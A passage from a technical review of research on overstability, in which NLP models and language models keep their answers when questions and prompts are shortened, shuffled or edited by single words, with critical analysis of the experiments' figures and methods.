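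The neutral result is easier to explain. A hypothesis of one or two words often neither follows from the premise nor conflicts with it, so "neutral" is a sensible label for a fragment with almost no content. People who chose it for that reason would have been right on the neutral pairs without learning anything from the fragment. Their accuracy also had less room to fall, because they had labeled only 55.40% of the full neutral pairs correctly.

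A preference for certain labels cannot explain all three SNLI scores together. If the fragments had carried no information, people would have chosen any given label at the same rate whether the correct answer was entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the three accuracies would add up to 100%, whatever labels people preferred. They add up to 140.9%, compared with 208% for the full hypotheses. By this rough measure, the readers kept a little over a third of their advantage over guessing. This is plausible, since one word can conflict with a premise, as "sleeping" does with a premise about people running.

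The word "nonsense" describes the reduced SQuAD questions better than the reduced hypotheses, because many of the hypotheses still gave some evidence for the label, though too little to justify high confidence.

The test also does not show that people need more words than the networks did. The search kept only fragments that preserved the network's answer, so the network's accuracy on them was 100% by construction. Nobody searched for the shortest fragments that would have preserved a person's answer.

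### Where the Broncos question lost its answer

The percentage of words removed is a poor indicator of when a text loses the information that matters. In the previous section's example, the question about where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl became unanswerable after the first deletion, which removed "Broncos". The paragraph gave one practice site for each of two teams, so a reasonable confidence in either site was then about one half.

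The next four deletions did little further harm, and the network's confidence stayed near 0.9. It fell to about 0.5 only when "Where" was deleted, five deletions later than it should have.

Leave-one-out importance would have exposed this error, because "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word in the full question. Feng and colleagues note that the method would miss cases where the model stops using a necessary word only after several harmless words have been removed.

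### Deleting the same words from every question

In the same year, Mudrakarta and colleagues chose one small vocabulary and deleted every other word from all the questions, rather than searching for the shortest version of each question. To choose the vocabulary, they used integrated gradients to score the words in each question, then ranked words by how often each had the top score. They measured accuracy as they let more of the ranked words back in.

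They tested a network that answers questions about images and has the same design as the one in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Its accuracy was 61.1% with full questions. As described earlier, most of the accuracy it kept with only the word "color" also remained with no question. Accuracy then rose almost steadily as the vocabulary grew to 5,305 words, so the rarer words contributed too. The words ranked just below "color" were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how".

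These words mostly reveal what type of answer the question calls for, such as a color, a number, or yes or no. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the network used them to identify the type and then chose among the few answers of that type that fit the image. This would work well for a photograph of a single yellow flower, where even a person who saw only the words "what color" could answer, but it would fail for a photograph with several prominent objects.

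#### A table that suggests its own answer

The second system, Neural Programmer, answered questions about tables from Wikipedia. It translated each question into a short program of four operations, each applied to a column, and ran the program on the table. Its accuracy was 33.5%, and it reached more than half of that with a vocabulary of five items: the words "many", "number", "after" and "total", and a marker that the system adds when the question matches something in the table.

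This result is weaker than it sounds because the system also kept scores that rank the columns by how well they match the question. Information from the deleted words could therefore still have reached the network through the marker and these scores.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also gave the system empty questions. It still produced a program for each table, which they called the table's default program. On average, 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched those in the default program. Some overlap is expected because the common default programs all started with an operation that selects the whole table and ended with one that prints a result. But the defaults also differed by subject. Tables with columns such as "rank", "gold" and "silver" tended to trigger a program that left out the last row, apparently because medal tables usually end with a row of totals.

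One question about such a table was "which nation earned the most gold medals?" With the question left empty, the default program skipped the last row, found the largest value in the "total" column and printed that row's nation. Given the real question, the system changed only part of this program, taking the first row instead of looking for the largest value. It gave the right answer because the table happened to list the nations in order of gold medals. When Mudrakarta and colleagues tested the system on altered versions of the tables, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

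Deleting common words such as "a", "the" and "at" from the questions lowered this system's accuracy to 28.5%. For example, removing "at" from "what ethnicity is at the top?" changed one of the operations and produced a wrong answer.

#### The text system

For the third system, a reading-comprehension network trained on SQuAD, Mudrakarta and colleagues studied 1,000 misleading sentences added to paragraphs by Jia and Liang's method, rather than measuring accuracy as they dropped words. Of these sentences, 508 had changed the network's answer. Attempts to mislead the network failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question, and 40% of the time otherwise.

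One question was where Victoria ranked in Australia by gross state product. An added sentence about Adelaide's rank misled the network when it placed Adelaide in Australia, but not when it placed Adelaide in New Zealand. The network therefore depended on the word "Australia", and deleting it would presumably have affected the answer. The network gave too little weight to "Victoria", which should have ruled out a sentence about Adelaide.

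### Arithmetic problems

A model is less likely to reach a correct answer by chance when it has to compose an equation. *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers* (Newcomb and Kalita, 2022) tested a small neural network on MaWPS, a collection of 2,373 school arithmetic problems. A program replaced the numbers in each problem with placeholders such as "number0" and "number1", and the network had to produce the equation. It solved 85.7% of the complete problems.

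They then applied input reduction to problems the network could solve, stopping when the answer became wrong. The network stayed correct until a median of 68.1% of the words (mean 62.3%) had been removed. One problem shrank to "his number0 each his number1 many", and the network still produced the right equation with 99% confidence. The word "each" suggests multiplication or division, but the fragment leaves out what is being counted.

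Fixed deletions on the same dataset had very different effects:

| What remained of the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All words | 85.7% |
| All words except prepositions | 83.2% |
| All words except verbs | 80.6% |
| All words except nouns | 69.9% |
| All words except nouns and verbs | 55.3% |
| Only nouns and number placeholders | 23.2% |
| Only number placeholders | 12.2% |

The words mattered, because accuracy was only 12.2% without them. A few words were often enough to solve a particular problem, but their part of speech varied from problem to problem. Newcomb and Kalita inferred that the network relied on trigger words such as "more" and "together". The 55.3% accuracy without nouns or verbs supports this, since a problem with both removed no longer describes any event.

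They also point out a weakness in their search. The network was extremely confident on almost every input, including those it got wrong, so the search ranked words by tiny differences in confidence. In one sequence, the confidence stayed between 0.99999 and 1 through the first eleven deletions. The search may therefore have removed important words early and stopped too soon, and a better ranking might have shortened the problems further.

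### Pruning the prompts of language models

Each network in these older experiments had learned one narrow task. A general language model has no fixed set of labels and continues a text one token at a time, so requiring its output to stay the same is much stricter. Yet a search can remove about the same share of the text in both cases.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, had a model with 6.9 billion parameters continue passages from Wikipedia. The passages averaged 39 tokens and the continuations about 8. The researchers then tried removing each token of a passage in turn and kept any shorter version that produced exactly the same continuation. They repeated this until removing any one of the remaining tokens would change the continuation.

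They could shorten more than 99.5% of the passages. On average they removed 23.8 tokens, or 61%. Five other open models, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, gave similar results. Many of the deletions came from the start of a passage, but 95% of the passages also lost at least one of their last ten tokens, though almost never the last one. For example, the model continued a passage ending with "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third" with "of which would come from the Treasury," and did the same when "the Government for" was removed.

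The models could do without most of the tokens but depended heavily on the order of the rest. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the remaining tokens, the new continuation had almost nothing in common with the old one. The average BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02, and keeping the last token in place raised it only to 0.03. A large removable share therefore does not imply that a model treats text as an unordered bag of words.

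The way the passages were selected may have inflated the 61%. Rakotonirina and colleagues were mainly studying unintelligible machine-made prompts of ten tokens, and they kept only passages for which they had found such a prompt with the same continuation. Every continuation was therefore one that ten tokens could trigger. The result is also hard to call overstability, because a Wikipedia passage has many acceptable continuations and shortening it does not make the original continuation wrong.

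### Minimizing worked examples

People often put worked examples in a language model's prompt to show what output they want, a method called few-shot prompting. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) measured how much of such a prompt the model needs. Their 1,749-character prompt showed how to turn requests for Python functions into lists of requirements and logical formulas. They tested it with two sets of new requests on six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, most of them released in 2024.

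Their search method came from software testing, where programmers use it to find the smallest input that triggers a bug. It cuts the prompt into pieces, tests each piece alone, then tests the prompt with each piece left out, and cuts more finely if none of these shorter prompts passes. A shorter prompt passed only if the model produced the same formulas as before for both sets of requests, and did so again when they repeated the test.

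On average the search removed 65.3% of the characters. They ran it at two temperatures, which control how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words:

| Model | Removed at temperature 0 | Removed at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3% | 84.3% |
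| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.8% | 78.4% |

The two largest models needed the least of the prompt. In a straight-line fit to the twelve results, the share of the prompt that could be removed rises by 4.3 percentage points for every 10 billion parameters, and size accounts for 54% of the variation. But the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needed less of the prompt than the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Alfageeh and colleagues report that a model's family, meaning its design and training, explains 91% of the variation. However, their analysis treats each of the six models as its own family, so the 91% mainly reflects the similarity between two runs of the same model. Six models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

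The search deleted 72.6% of the characters in the prompt's notes on how one example related to the next, but 42.6% of those in the labels that identify each example. Much of the deleted text was redundant. The prompt stated each requirement once in an ordinary sentence and again in a numbered list, and a person could also have learned the format from just one of them. The search also left the new requests whole, so the models never lost the information they had to process. A larger model may need less of a demonstration to recognize the format.

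However, the shortened prompts were less reliable than the originals. In ten further runs at temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced the original requirements every time, and the other two made occasional errors. The prompts also often failed in other models. With the version for Llama-3.3-70B, which was about 29 tokens long, the other models averaged less than half of the original accuracy. None of the other five models produced usable output from the prompt found for Qwen-2.5-32B at temperature 0. The search showed only that the deleted text was redundant for one model on two test cases.

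### Telegraphic questions

A fixed rule gives a better idea of what happens when people shorten their questions without checking the result. Some users now write to language models in clipped "caveman" style to save money, since providers charge by the token. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested this with eight models on five datasets. A program deleted words by part of speech at four levels:

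- Level 1 removes determiners, prepositions, conjunctions, particles, the word "to", and modal verbs such as "can".
- Level 2 keeps only nouns, verbs and numbers.
- Level 3 keeps only nouns and numbers.
- Level 4 keeps the first fifteen tokens of what level 3 leaves.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the combinations in which the model did well on the full text. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last row shows the maximum length of the model's response, which also decreased from level to level.

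| Model and dataset | Full text | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GSM8K | 90.8 | 82.8 | 41.5 | 18.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 89.8 | 74.4 | 22.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GSM8K | 77.4 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, BoolQ | 81.5 | 74.1 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 82.9 | 77.2 | 46.4 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BoolQ | 82.6 | 77.0 | 38.7 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
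| *Response limit (tokens)* | 400 | 300 | 200 | 150 | 20 |

(The version that the paper lists for "GPT-5.4" has the name of the original GPT-5 from August 2025, so the first row may describe that model.)

Level 1, the most informative, removed about 15 tokens from questions that averaged about 70, a little over a fifth. GPT-4o lost 15 percentage points on the mathematics problems, although searches had removed three times as large a share of other texts without changing the output. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it fits the results for the arithmetic network, probably for the same reason. A rule deletes every preposition, while a search may keep the ones that matter.

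The steep fall from level 2 onward is harder to interpret because of the limit on response length. Adeyemi and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5's responses to a set of multiple-choice questions averaged 181 tokens at level 2, where the limit was 200, and 147 at level 3, where it was 150. At level 4 the average was exactly 20, the maximum. Most responses at levels 3 and 4 must have reached the limit, possibly before the model had stated an answer.

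Wrong guesses alone cannot explain the BoolQ scores. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would be right about half the time, yet the three models scored below 7% at level 3, so they must usually have given no answer that the scoring program could recognize. Some responses may have been cut off, and in others the model may have asked for the missing text or said that the question made no sense. The program counted a response as correct only if it matched the answer to the original question, so a model that rightly objected to an incomplete question would have lost points. The low scores are therefore not evidence of overstability, and some may even reflect the opposite, because the model noticed that something was missing.

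Several models also wrote longer responses to the clipped questions. At level 1, averaged over the five datasets, GPT-5.4 wrote 18 more tokens per response than with the full question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 13 more and Claude Haiku 4.5 10 more. The extra text did not make up for the missing words. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 56.1%. Because output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, the shorter questions cost more to run on these three models.

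### Redundant words and necessary words

In one reduction sequence that Newcomb and Kalita print, the search removed redundant words first and then words needed to solve the problem. In the problem, Emily collects some cards, her father gives her more, Bruce has some apples, and the question is how many cards Emily has. The search first removed "does", "has", "how", "collects" and the "'s" after Emily's name. The result was clumsy, but a reader could still solve it. The search then removed every "Emily", followed by "gives" and "more", after which a reader could no longer tell whether the number of cards had gone up or down. The network kept giving the correct equation through five more deletions. Its confidence was 0.995 on the final text, "number0. number1. Bruce number2 apples."

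In this last fragment, "Bruce" and "apples" still set the third number apart from the other two, and the network gave a wrong equation once "Bruce" was removed. But nothing in the fragment indicates that the first two numbers should be added rather than subtracted. The network may have defaulted to addition because it was common in the training data.

The percentage of a text removed does not show whether the deletions took only redundant words or also information needed to answer. Emily's problem still had everything a reader needed after five deletions, but the Broncos question became unanswerable after one. Redundancy can also be hard to see in advance. For example, descriptive function names let models solve programming problems after most of the description had been removed.

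Even level 1 of the telegraphic questions mixes the two. Many determiners and prepositions are easy to restore, but level 1 also removes "each", which is a determiner, and "than", which counts as a preposition in the scheme the program used. "There are 8 pens in each of 3 boxes" becomes "There are 8 pens 3 boxes", which could mean 24 pens or 8. In the experiments described here, only Feng and colleagues also gave the shortened texts to people. Without that comparison, GPT-5.4's score of 82.8% at level 1 could mean that it is good at restoring missing words, or that it also answers problems that no longer have a definite answer.

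## Which changes of meaning do models fail to notice?

Deleting words from a text often leaves it with no clear correct answer, so a model's response is easier to judge when one name is replaced with another. Changing "Italy" to "Las Vegas" in a question leaves it just as readable, and if the paragraph never mentions Las Vegas, the correct response is "no answer". Researchers have tested models with such replacements, with changes to word order, and with edits to single decisive words.

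### Swapping names in a question

Welbl and colleagues wrote a program that searches for altered questions to which a model wrongly gives its old answer. Their main target was BERT Large, a network that Google released in 2018 after training it on a large body of general text. They trained it further on SQuAD 2.0, so it could respond "no answer". The program made two kinds of change:

- Entity swaps replace a name with another of the same type. "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas?"
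- Part-of-speech swaps replace a word with another of the same grammatical class, such as "patronized" with "betrayed".

The replacements came from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training data, which supplied an average of 5,126 names per entity type and 2,337 words per part of speech. For a paragraph t, a question q and the model's answer a, the search works as follows:

1. Draw up to η random replacements of the right type and run the model on each altered question q′.
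2. If P(a | t, q′) > P(a | t, q), meaning that the old answer has become more probable, stop and count a success.
3. Otherwise, keep the five altered questions that give the old answer the highest probability, and make a further swap in each. Give up after ρ rounds.

The search takes at most 5ρη runs of the model per question, or 7,680 for the largest budget of six rounds and 256 replacements. Its test for success is stricter than the definition of overstability, which requires only that the answer stay the same. If a swap lowers the probability of the old answer from 0.95 to 0.90, the model may still give that answer, but the search does not count the swap as a success.

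With entity swaps and the largest budget, the search succeeded on 54.7% of questions for BERT and 34.5% for RoBERTa, a later network with a similar design. These figures exclude questions to which the model had already responded "no answer". Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions for BERT after a single round with 32 replacements, and on up to 95% with more computation.

However, some of the altered questions still had the same correct answer, and others made no sense. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind on BERT:

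| The altered question | Entity swaps | Part-of-speech swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Has a different answer or none (a valid attack) | 84% | 51% |
| Has the same answer as before | 5% | 15% |
| Is incoherent, such as "Who built the monks?" | 5% | 24% |
| Is ungrammatical | 6% | 10% |

One valid attack changed "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" to ask about Tuvalu instead.

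If 84% of the successful entity attacks were valid, the search found a real error for 0.547 × 0.84, or about 46%, of the questions. Because only 100 cases were inspected, sampling error gives a range of roughly 42% to 50%. The figure is probably an underestimate, because the search stopped at its first success and may have missed a valid attack when that success was invalid. The same calculation for part-of-speech swaps gives 0.95 × 0.51, or about 48%, if the 95% success rate was measured with the same search budget as the inspected cases. The much higher success rate of these swaps therefore seems to come mostly from invalid questions.

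The 46% is the share of questions for which at least one of many attempted swaps worked, not the share of all name changes that BERT overlooked. With one round and 32 replacements, entity swaps succeeded on 34% of questions. If each replacement had the same independent chance of success, 1.3% would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − 0.987³² is about 0.34. Questions surely differ in how vulnerable they are, but a model can react to the great majority of swaps and still miss at least one in a third of the questions. Welbl and colleagues also searched a large collection of existing questions for ones that would keep the old answer, but this rarely worked.

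The model was already less confident and less accurate on the questions that the search could attack. Its average confidence in its original answer was 72.9% for these questions and 83.8% for the others. Its original answers matched the reference exactly for 56.4% of these questions, compared with 73.0% for the whole test set. In many cases, the model therefore kept an answer that had been inexact or wrong from the start.

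Questions beginning with "what" made up 42.1% of the vulnerable questions and 56.4% of the others. This may be because "where" or "when" narrows the answer down more than "what" does, to a place or a date, so a model can often find the answer without using the rest of the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues had suspected a similar shortcut in their network for questions about images. Names of countries and cities were especially easy to swap, perhaps because networks represent them by similar embeddings.

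BERT and RoBERTa were vulnerable on many of the same questions. When the search succeeded against RoBERTa on a question, it also succeeded against BERT 90.7% of the time. But the exact altered question that worked on RoBERTa worked on BERT only 17.5% of the time, so the two models usually missed different name changes. Adding altered questions to the training data considerably reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

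### Shuffling the words

Another way to change a text is to keep its words but change their order. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) applied nine "destructive transformations", each meant to turn a text into nonsense. They tested RoBERTa on five datasets, including MNLI (an entailment dataset like SNLI but with texts from several genres) and SST-2 (sentences from film reviews that a model has to label positive or negative). In the entailment task, they changed only the hypothesis.

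The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same. Importance here is the gradient approximation described earlier.

| Transformation | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the words alphabetically | 79.1 | 83.3 |
| Reverse their order | 76.9 | 82.5 |
| Shuffle them until no two original neighbors are together | 79.4 | 84.8 |
| Delete the less important half | 69.4 | 82.5 |
| Replace the less important half with random words | 63.0 | 78.1 |
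| Replace the less important half with an important word, repeated | 49.7 | 81.3 |
| Generate a text with a crude translation program trained on one label | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| Use the premise, sorted alphabetically, as the hypothesis | 90.5* | – |
| Use one important word of the premise as the hypothesis | 80.4* | – |
| *Expected from random guessing* | 33.3 | 50.0 |

(* For these two, the figure is the percentage of examples that the model labeled "entailment", because the new hypothesis is copied from the premise.)

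In one example, the premise was that in reviewing a history it is important to make some crucial distinctions. RoBERTa correctly labeled "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" as entailed, with a probability of 0.99. It gave the same label, with a probability of 0.97, to the same words in scrambled order, "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the".

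Such high confidence was typical. Averaged over the transformations, confidence was 94.6% on MNLI, compared with 98.3% for the original texts, and 99.1% on SST-2, compared with 99.8%. Ten other networks gave similar results, including two that process words strictly in sequence. Averaged over all nine transformations, the eleven networks kept between 67% and 76% of their MNLI predictions. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) had already found that BERT classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions on many language tasks when the words were in random order.

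Keeping the same prediction is less clearly a mistake here than when a name is swapped. Gupta and colleagues argue that no label is correct for a meaningless text, so a reliable model would guess at random with low confidence. Crowdworkers found 80% to 100% of the transformed texts incomprehensible, depending on the transformation, compared with 8% of the originals. But an incomprehensible text can still contain evidence for a label. A shuffled review with the words "dull" and "tedious" is probably negative, and a reader who had to choose a label would choose that one.

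Gupta and colleagues tested this possibility for entailment. They asked crowdworkers to try to reconstruct 450 transformed examples and then label them. The workers chose the correct label in 35% of cases, close to the 33% expected from guessing, compared with 77% for the original texts. The comparison with RoBERTa is a little unfair, because three of the nine transformations discard the original hypothesis, which affects 150 of the 450 examples. Even if the workers got all 150 wrong, they labelled only about 53% of the rest correctly. So for entailment, people could not recover anything that justified the models' confidence. There is no such comparison for the film reviews, where individual words probably reveal more about the correct label.

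In a further experiment, RoBERTa models trained for each task only on shuffled examples reached 84.6% accuracy on normal MNLI text and 92.0% on normal SST-2 text, 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points lower than with normal training. A model can therefore learn nearly everything it needs for these datasets without using the order of the words in the training examples. This result reflects the datasets as much as the model, and it does not show that a model with normal training ignores word order when it is available.

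### When word order decides the answer

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) explains why shuffling words may be a poor test of whether a model uses their order. Given only the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion", most people will assume that the chef did the chopping. In most sentences, word order repeats what the words already suggest, so a model that loses the order often loses little information. A better test uses sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", where the order contradicts the obvious guess.

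#### Swapping the subject and the object

Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, had already built such a test for entailment. They made hypotheses by swapping the subject and object in 971 SNLI sentences. For example, "a dog chases a cat" would be paired with "a cat chases a dog". In another 1,783 pairs, the premise and the hypothesis attached the same adjective to different nouns. A sentence entails itself, so a model that treats the two versions as identical will answer "entailment".

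Seven of the best networks of the time labeled between 84.9% and 99.7% of the swapped pairs as entailment, while people did so for 2%. For the moved adjectives, the networks chose entailment for between 55.0% and 99.9% of pairs, and people did for 10%. These are clear cases of overstability because the edited sentences are readable and people agree that their meaning has changed.

One of the networks compares the words of the two sentences without recording their positions, so it cannot distinguish a sentence from its swapped version. It gave the highest figure in both tests. The other networks did process word order or sentence structure, but made little use of it here.

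Ordinary test scores had concealed the problem. Two of the networks lost only about 1.4 percentage points on SNLI when Nie and colleagues trained them on shuffled sentences. To find examples where structure matters, they trained a simple classifier on individual words and on pairs of words, one from each sentence. They then selected the SNLI examples for which it gave a wrong label a probability of at least 0.7. On these 999 examples the difference was larger:

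| | All SNLI test examples | Examples on which single words mislead |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM (one of the networks), normal training | 88.2% | 55.3% |
| ESIM, trained on shuffled sentences | 86.8% | 45.5% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 33.8% | 43.3% |
| People | 88.3% | 80.8% |

When trained without word order, the network scored barely higher on the selected examples than a program that always gives the same label. Training with word order raised its score by ten points, so it had learned something about structure, but it still scored far below humans.

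#### What later models represent

Those seven networks predate BERT. Papadimitriou and colleagues used probes to test whether BERT and GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, registered word order. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a word from a model's internal representation of it, in this case whether a noun is a subject or an object. The researchers trained one probe for each layer, using 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences.

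The probes worked at every layer for nouns in their expected role. For nouns in an unexpected role, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual role, and the probes could recover the correct one only from the later layers. Swapping the subject and object of a sentence gave the same result. The later layers represented "onion" differently depending on whether it did the chopping, although the sentences contained the same words. When words were randomly moved by up to two places, the probes did no better than chance on the unexpected cases, so the models had relied on the exact word order rather than a rough one.

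This is good evidence that BERT and GPT-2 represent word order, including in the rare sentences where it overrides the obvious reading. It is weaker evidence that their predictions depend on word order, because a classifier built on a network may base its label on simpler features even when a probe can find word-order information inside that network.

#### Tasks that need word order

Researchers trained a version of RoBERTa from scratch on text with the words of each sentence in random order. After further training on particular tasks, it scored only about 3.3 points lower on a standard collection of language tests than a version trained on normal text. Another group, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), compared the two versions' predictions on harder tests in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*.

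The average loss was again small on two of the eight tests, at 1.75 points, but it was 8.1 points on the other six. The score on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, fell from 73.5 to 61.1. On WinoGrande, where a model has to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, and guessing would give 50%. In a related example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," a reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is, and in English only word order shows this.

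ReCoRD and WinoGrande were filtered to remove examples that a program could solve from simple cues. This fits the result from SNLI, where training on shuffled text hurt performance only slightly overall but a lot on examples that could not be solved from single words.

The experiment probably also understates the value of word order, because the shuffled model still had some information about it. The experiment shuffled words before splitting them into subword tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed in order. In short sentences, some neighboring words also stayed together by chance. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's internal representations could tell which of two words came first in 65% to 72% of cases. A version of RoBERTa without position information scored close to chance on this test and only 23.8 on ReCoRD.

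The evidence therefore does not support the general claim that these models ignored word order. Classifiers often kept their predictions on shuffled text because the individual words predicted the label well enough. Word order also strongly affects the text that language models generate. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled shortened prompts, they got almost entirely different continuations. The older entailment networks ignored differences in order that people found obvious, but the probes suggest that BERT and GPT-2 at least detected them.

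### One-word edits to programming problems

A large language model can write a whole program or argument, so its response can show in more detail whether it followed an edit. Ismailov and Asanova gave 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, to six models from 2025: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In the test with changed words described earlier, 54% of the programs failed the original problem's tests, which counted as a reaction to the change.

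Each problem went through as many as ten successive edits, and the 54% covers all the stages. By the tenth edit, fewer than 30% of programs from most models still passed, so the pass rate after the first edit or two must have been higher than the overall 46%. The models therefore reacted to a single edit less often than the 54% suggests.

Grading with the old tests is a more serious problem, because either result can have two causes:

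| | The program passes the old tests | The program fails the old tests |
|---|---|---|
| **The model followed the edit** | The old tests happen to suit the new problem as well | The model adapted |
| **The model did not follow the edit** | The model reused the old solution | The program has a bug |

Before any edit, the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems. If they kept failing that share for unrelated reasons, only about 46% to 50% of the programs reacted to the edits. Nobody ran the programs on tests for the new problems, so the share that solved those problems is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the edits, with instructions to change one word so that the old solution would no longer pass, but no program checked that it had succeeded. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the new problems may have been compatible with the old tests, in which case a program could pass whether or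 not it reacted to the edit.

#### Memorized problems

LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so the models were probably trained on many of them. A model might then reuse a familiar solution either because it overlooked the new word or because it treated the word as a mistake, and the test cannot show which.

In half of the experiments with the three models without extended reasoning, the function in the supplied code kept its descriptive name. If the text asks for a minimum but the function is called something like "maxSubArray", the prompt contains conflicting instructions, and a model that follows the name has not necessarily overlooked the text. With the original name, 46% of the programs passed the old tests, compared with 34% with a neutral name. Some of the apparent overstability therefore came from the name. But a neutral name also makes a problem harder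 to recognize, so some of the additional failures on those tests may have been ordinary errors.

#### Reasoning models

The data do not show that the reasoning models were less sensitive than the ordinary ones to changes in decisive words, although the paper's summary describes them as less sensitive to changed words. The reasoning models passed the old tests 1.6 percentage points more often, but this difference was not statistically significant. Another experiment, which replaced ordinary nouns with obscure technical terms, found a significant difference of 4.0 points.

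To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning models only with neutral function names. The comparison also does not separate the effect of reasoning from general ability, since GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are different models. A model that makes fewer programming errors will pass the old tests more often whenever it reuses the old solution, even if it is no worse at noticing edits. The safest conclusion is that reasoning did not visibly help in this test.

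The technical terms are also hard to interpret. One problem asked for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken series of "non-space characters". After several edits, this became "non-space phonemes" and then "non-space morphemes". All six models still split the text at the spaces. Phonemes are units of sound, so it is unclear what a program that receives a written string should do with them. A human programmer might well assume that the wording was a mistake and write the same code. Across this experiment, 56% of the programs passed the old tests when the function kept its name, but it is unclear how many should have failed.

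#### How much text was deleted

The deletion experiment has a different problem. According to the paper's summary, the models still passed in 85% of cases "even after losing 90% of the prompt". But the description of the method says that each step deleted 10% of the *remaining* tokens. After ten steps, this leaves

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so 35% of the text remains and only 65% is gone. Deleting 90% in this way would take 22 steps. If each step had instead removed 10% of the original text, nine steps would have deleted 90% and the tenth would have left nothing.

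Elsewhere, the paper gives 85% as the average pass rate over the experiment. With the stated method, prompts would still keep an average of about 59% of their text across the ten steps. The deletions also left code and punctuation in place, so the function name and its input types remained. An 85% pass rate is much less surprising under these conditions, especially for familiar problems.

### Logic problems with a new answer

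Tests based on well-known problems are more informative if the new correct answer is available. Many such tests in mathematics replace the numbers or names in a problem, which changes the answer but leaves the method of solving it the same. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, changed the logic instead. They started from existing logic problems that had been translated into formal notation and proceeded in four steps:

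1. Change one operator, such as "or" to "and", or "less than" to "greater than".
2. Have a theorem prover or similar program work out the new answer.
3. Have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, revise the original sentence to match. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes "The blue book is to the left of the yellow book".
4. Give the revised problem to the models under test and compare their answers with both the old and the new answer.

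This avoids the main weakness of the programming experiment, because a model that adapts correctly gets a different result from one that makes a mistake. The tests covered seven open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on two datasets. In FOLIO, a model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, and in Logical Deduction, it must work out the order of several objects from clues.

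The table shows how often each model gave the old answer after an edit made that answer wrong. It also shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unedited problems.

| Model | FOLIO: gave the old answer | FOLIO: change in accuracy | Deduction: gave the old answer | Deduction: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 36.2% | −27.3 | 24.0% | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 30.4% | −29.3 | 13.1% | −0.3 |
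| Gemma 3, 12B | 29.0% | −16.0 | 17.1% | −7.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 27.5% | −23.3 | 13.1% | −13.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 42.0% | −21.3 | 16.0% | −8.7 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 15.9% | −22.7 | 3.4% | −0.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.2% | −4.7 | 18.9% | −8.2 |

Edits that left the answer unchanged had much smaller effects, between −5.6 and +5.9 points, so the large losses on FOLIO did not come from the revised wording alone. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest the models relied partly on patterns learned from the original problems and answers.

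The retention rates support this only weakly. FOLIO's three possible answers are true, false and uncertain, so a model that guessed at random would give the old answer a third of the time, which is more often than five of the seven models did. Thatikonda and colleagues tested whether the rates were above 10%, a much lower threshold. The FOLIO percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 69, so there were probably only 69 edited problems. Llama's 42.0% would then be 29 problems. Guessing would be expected to give 23, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

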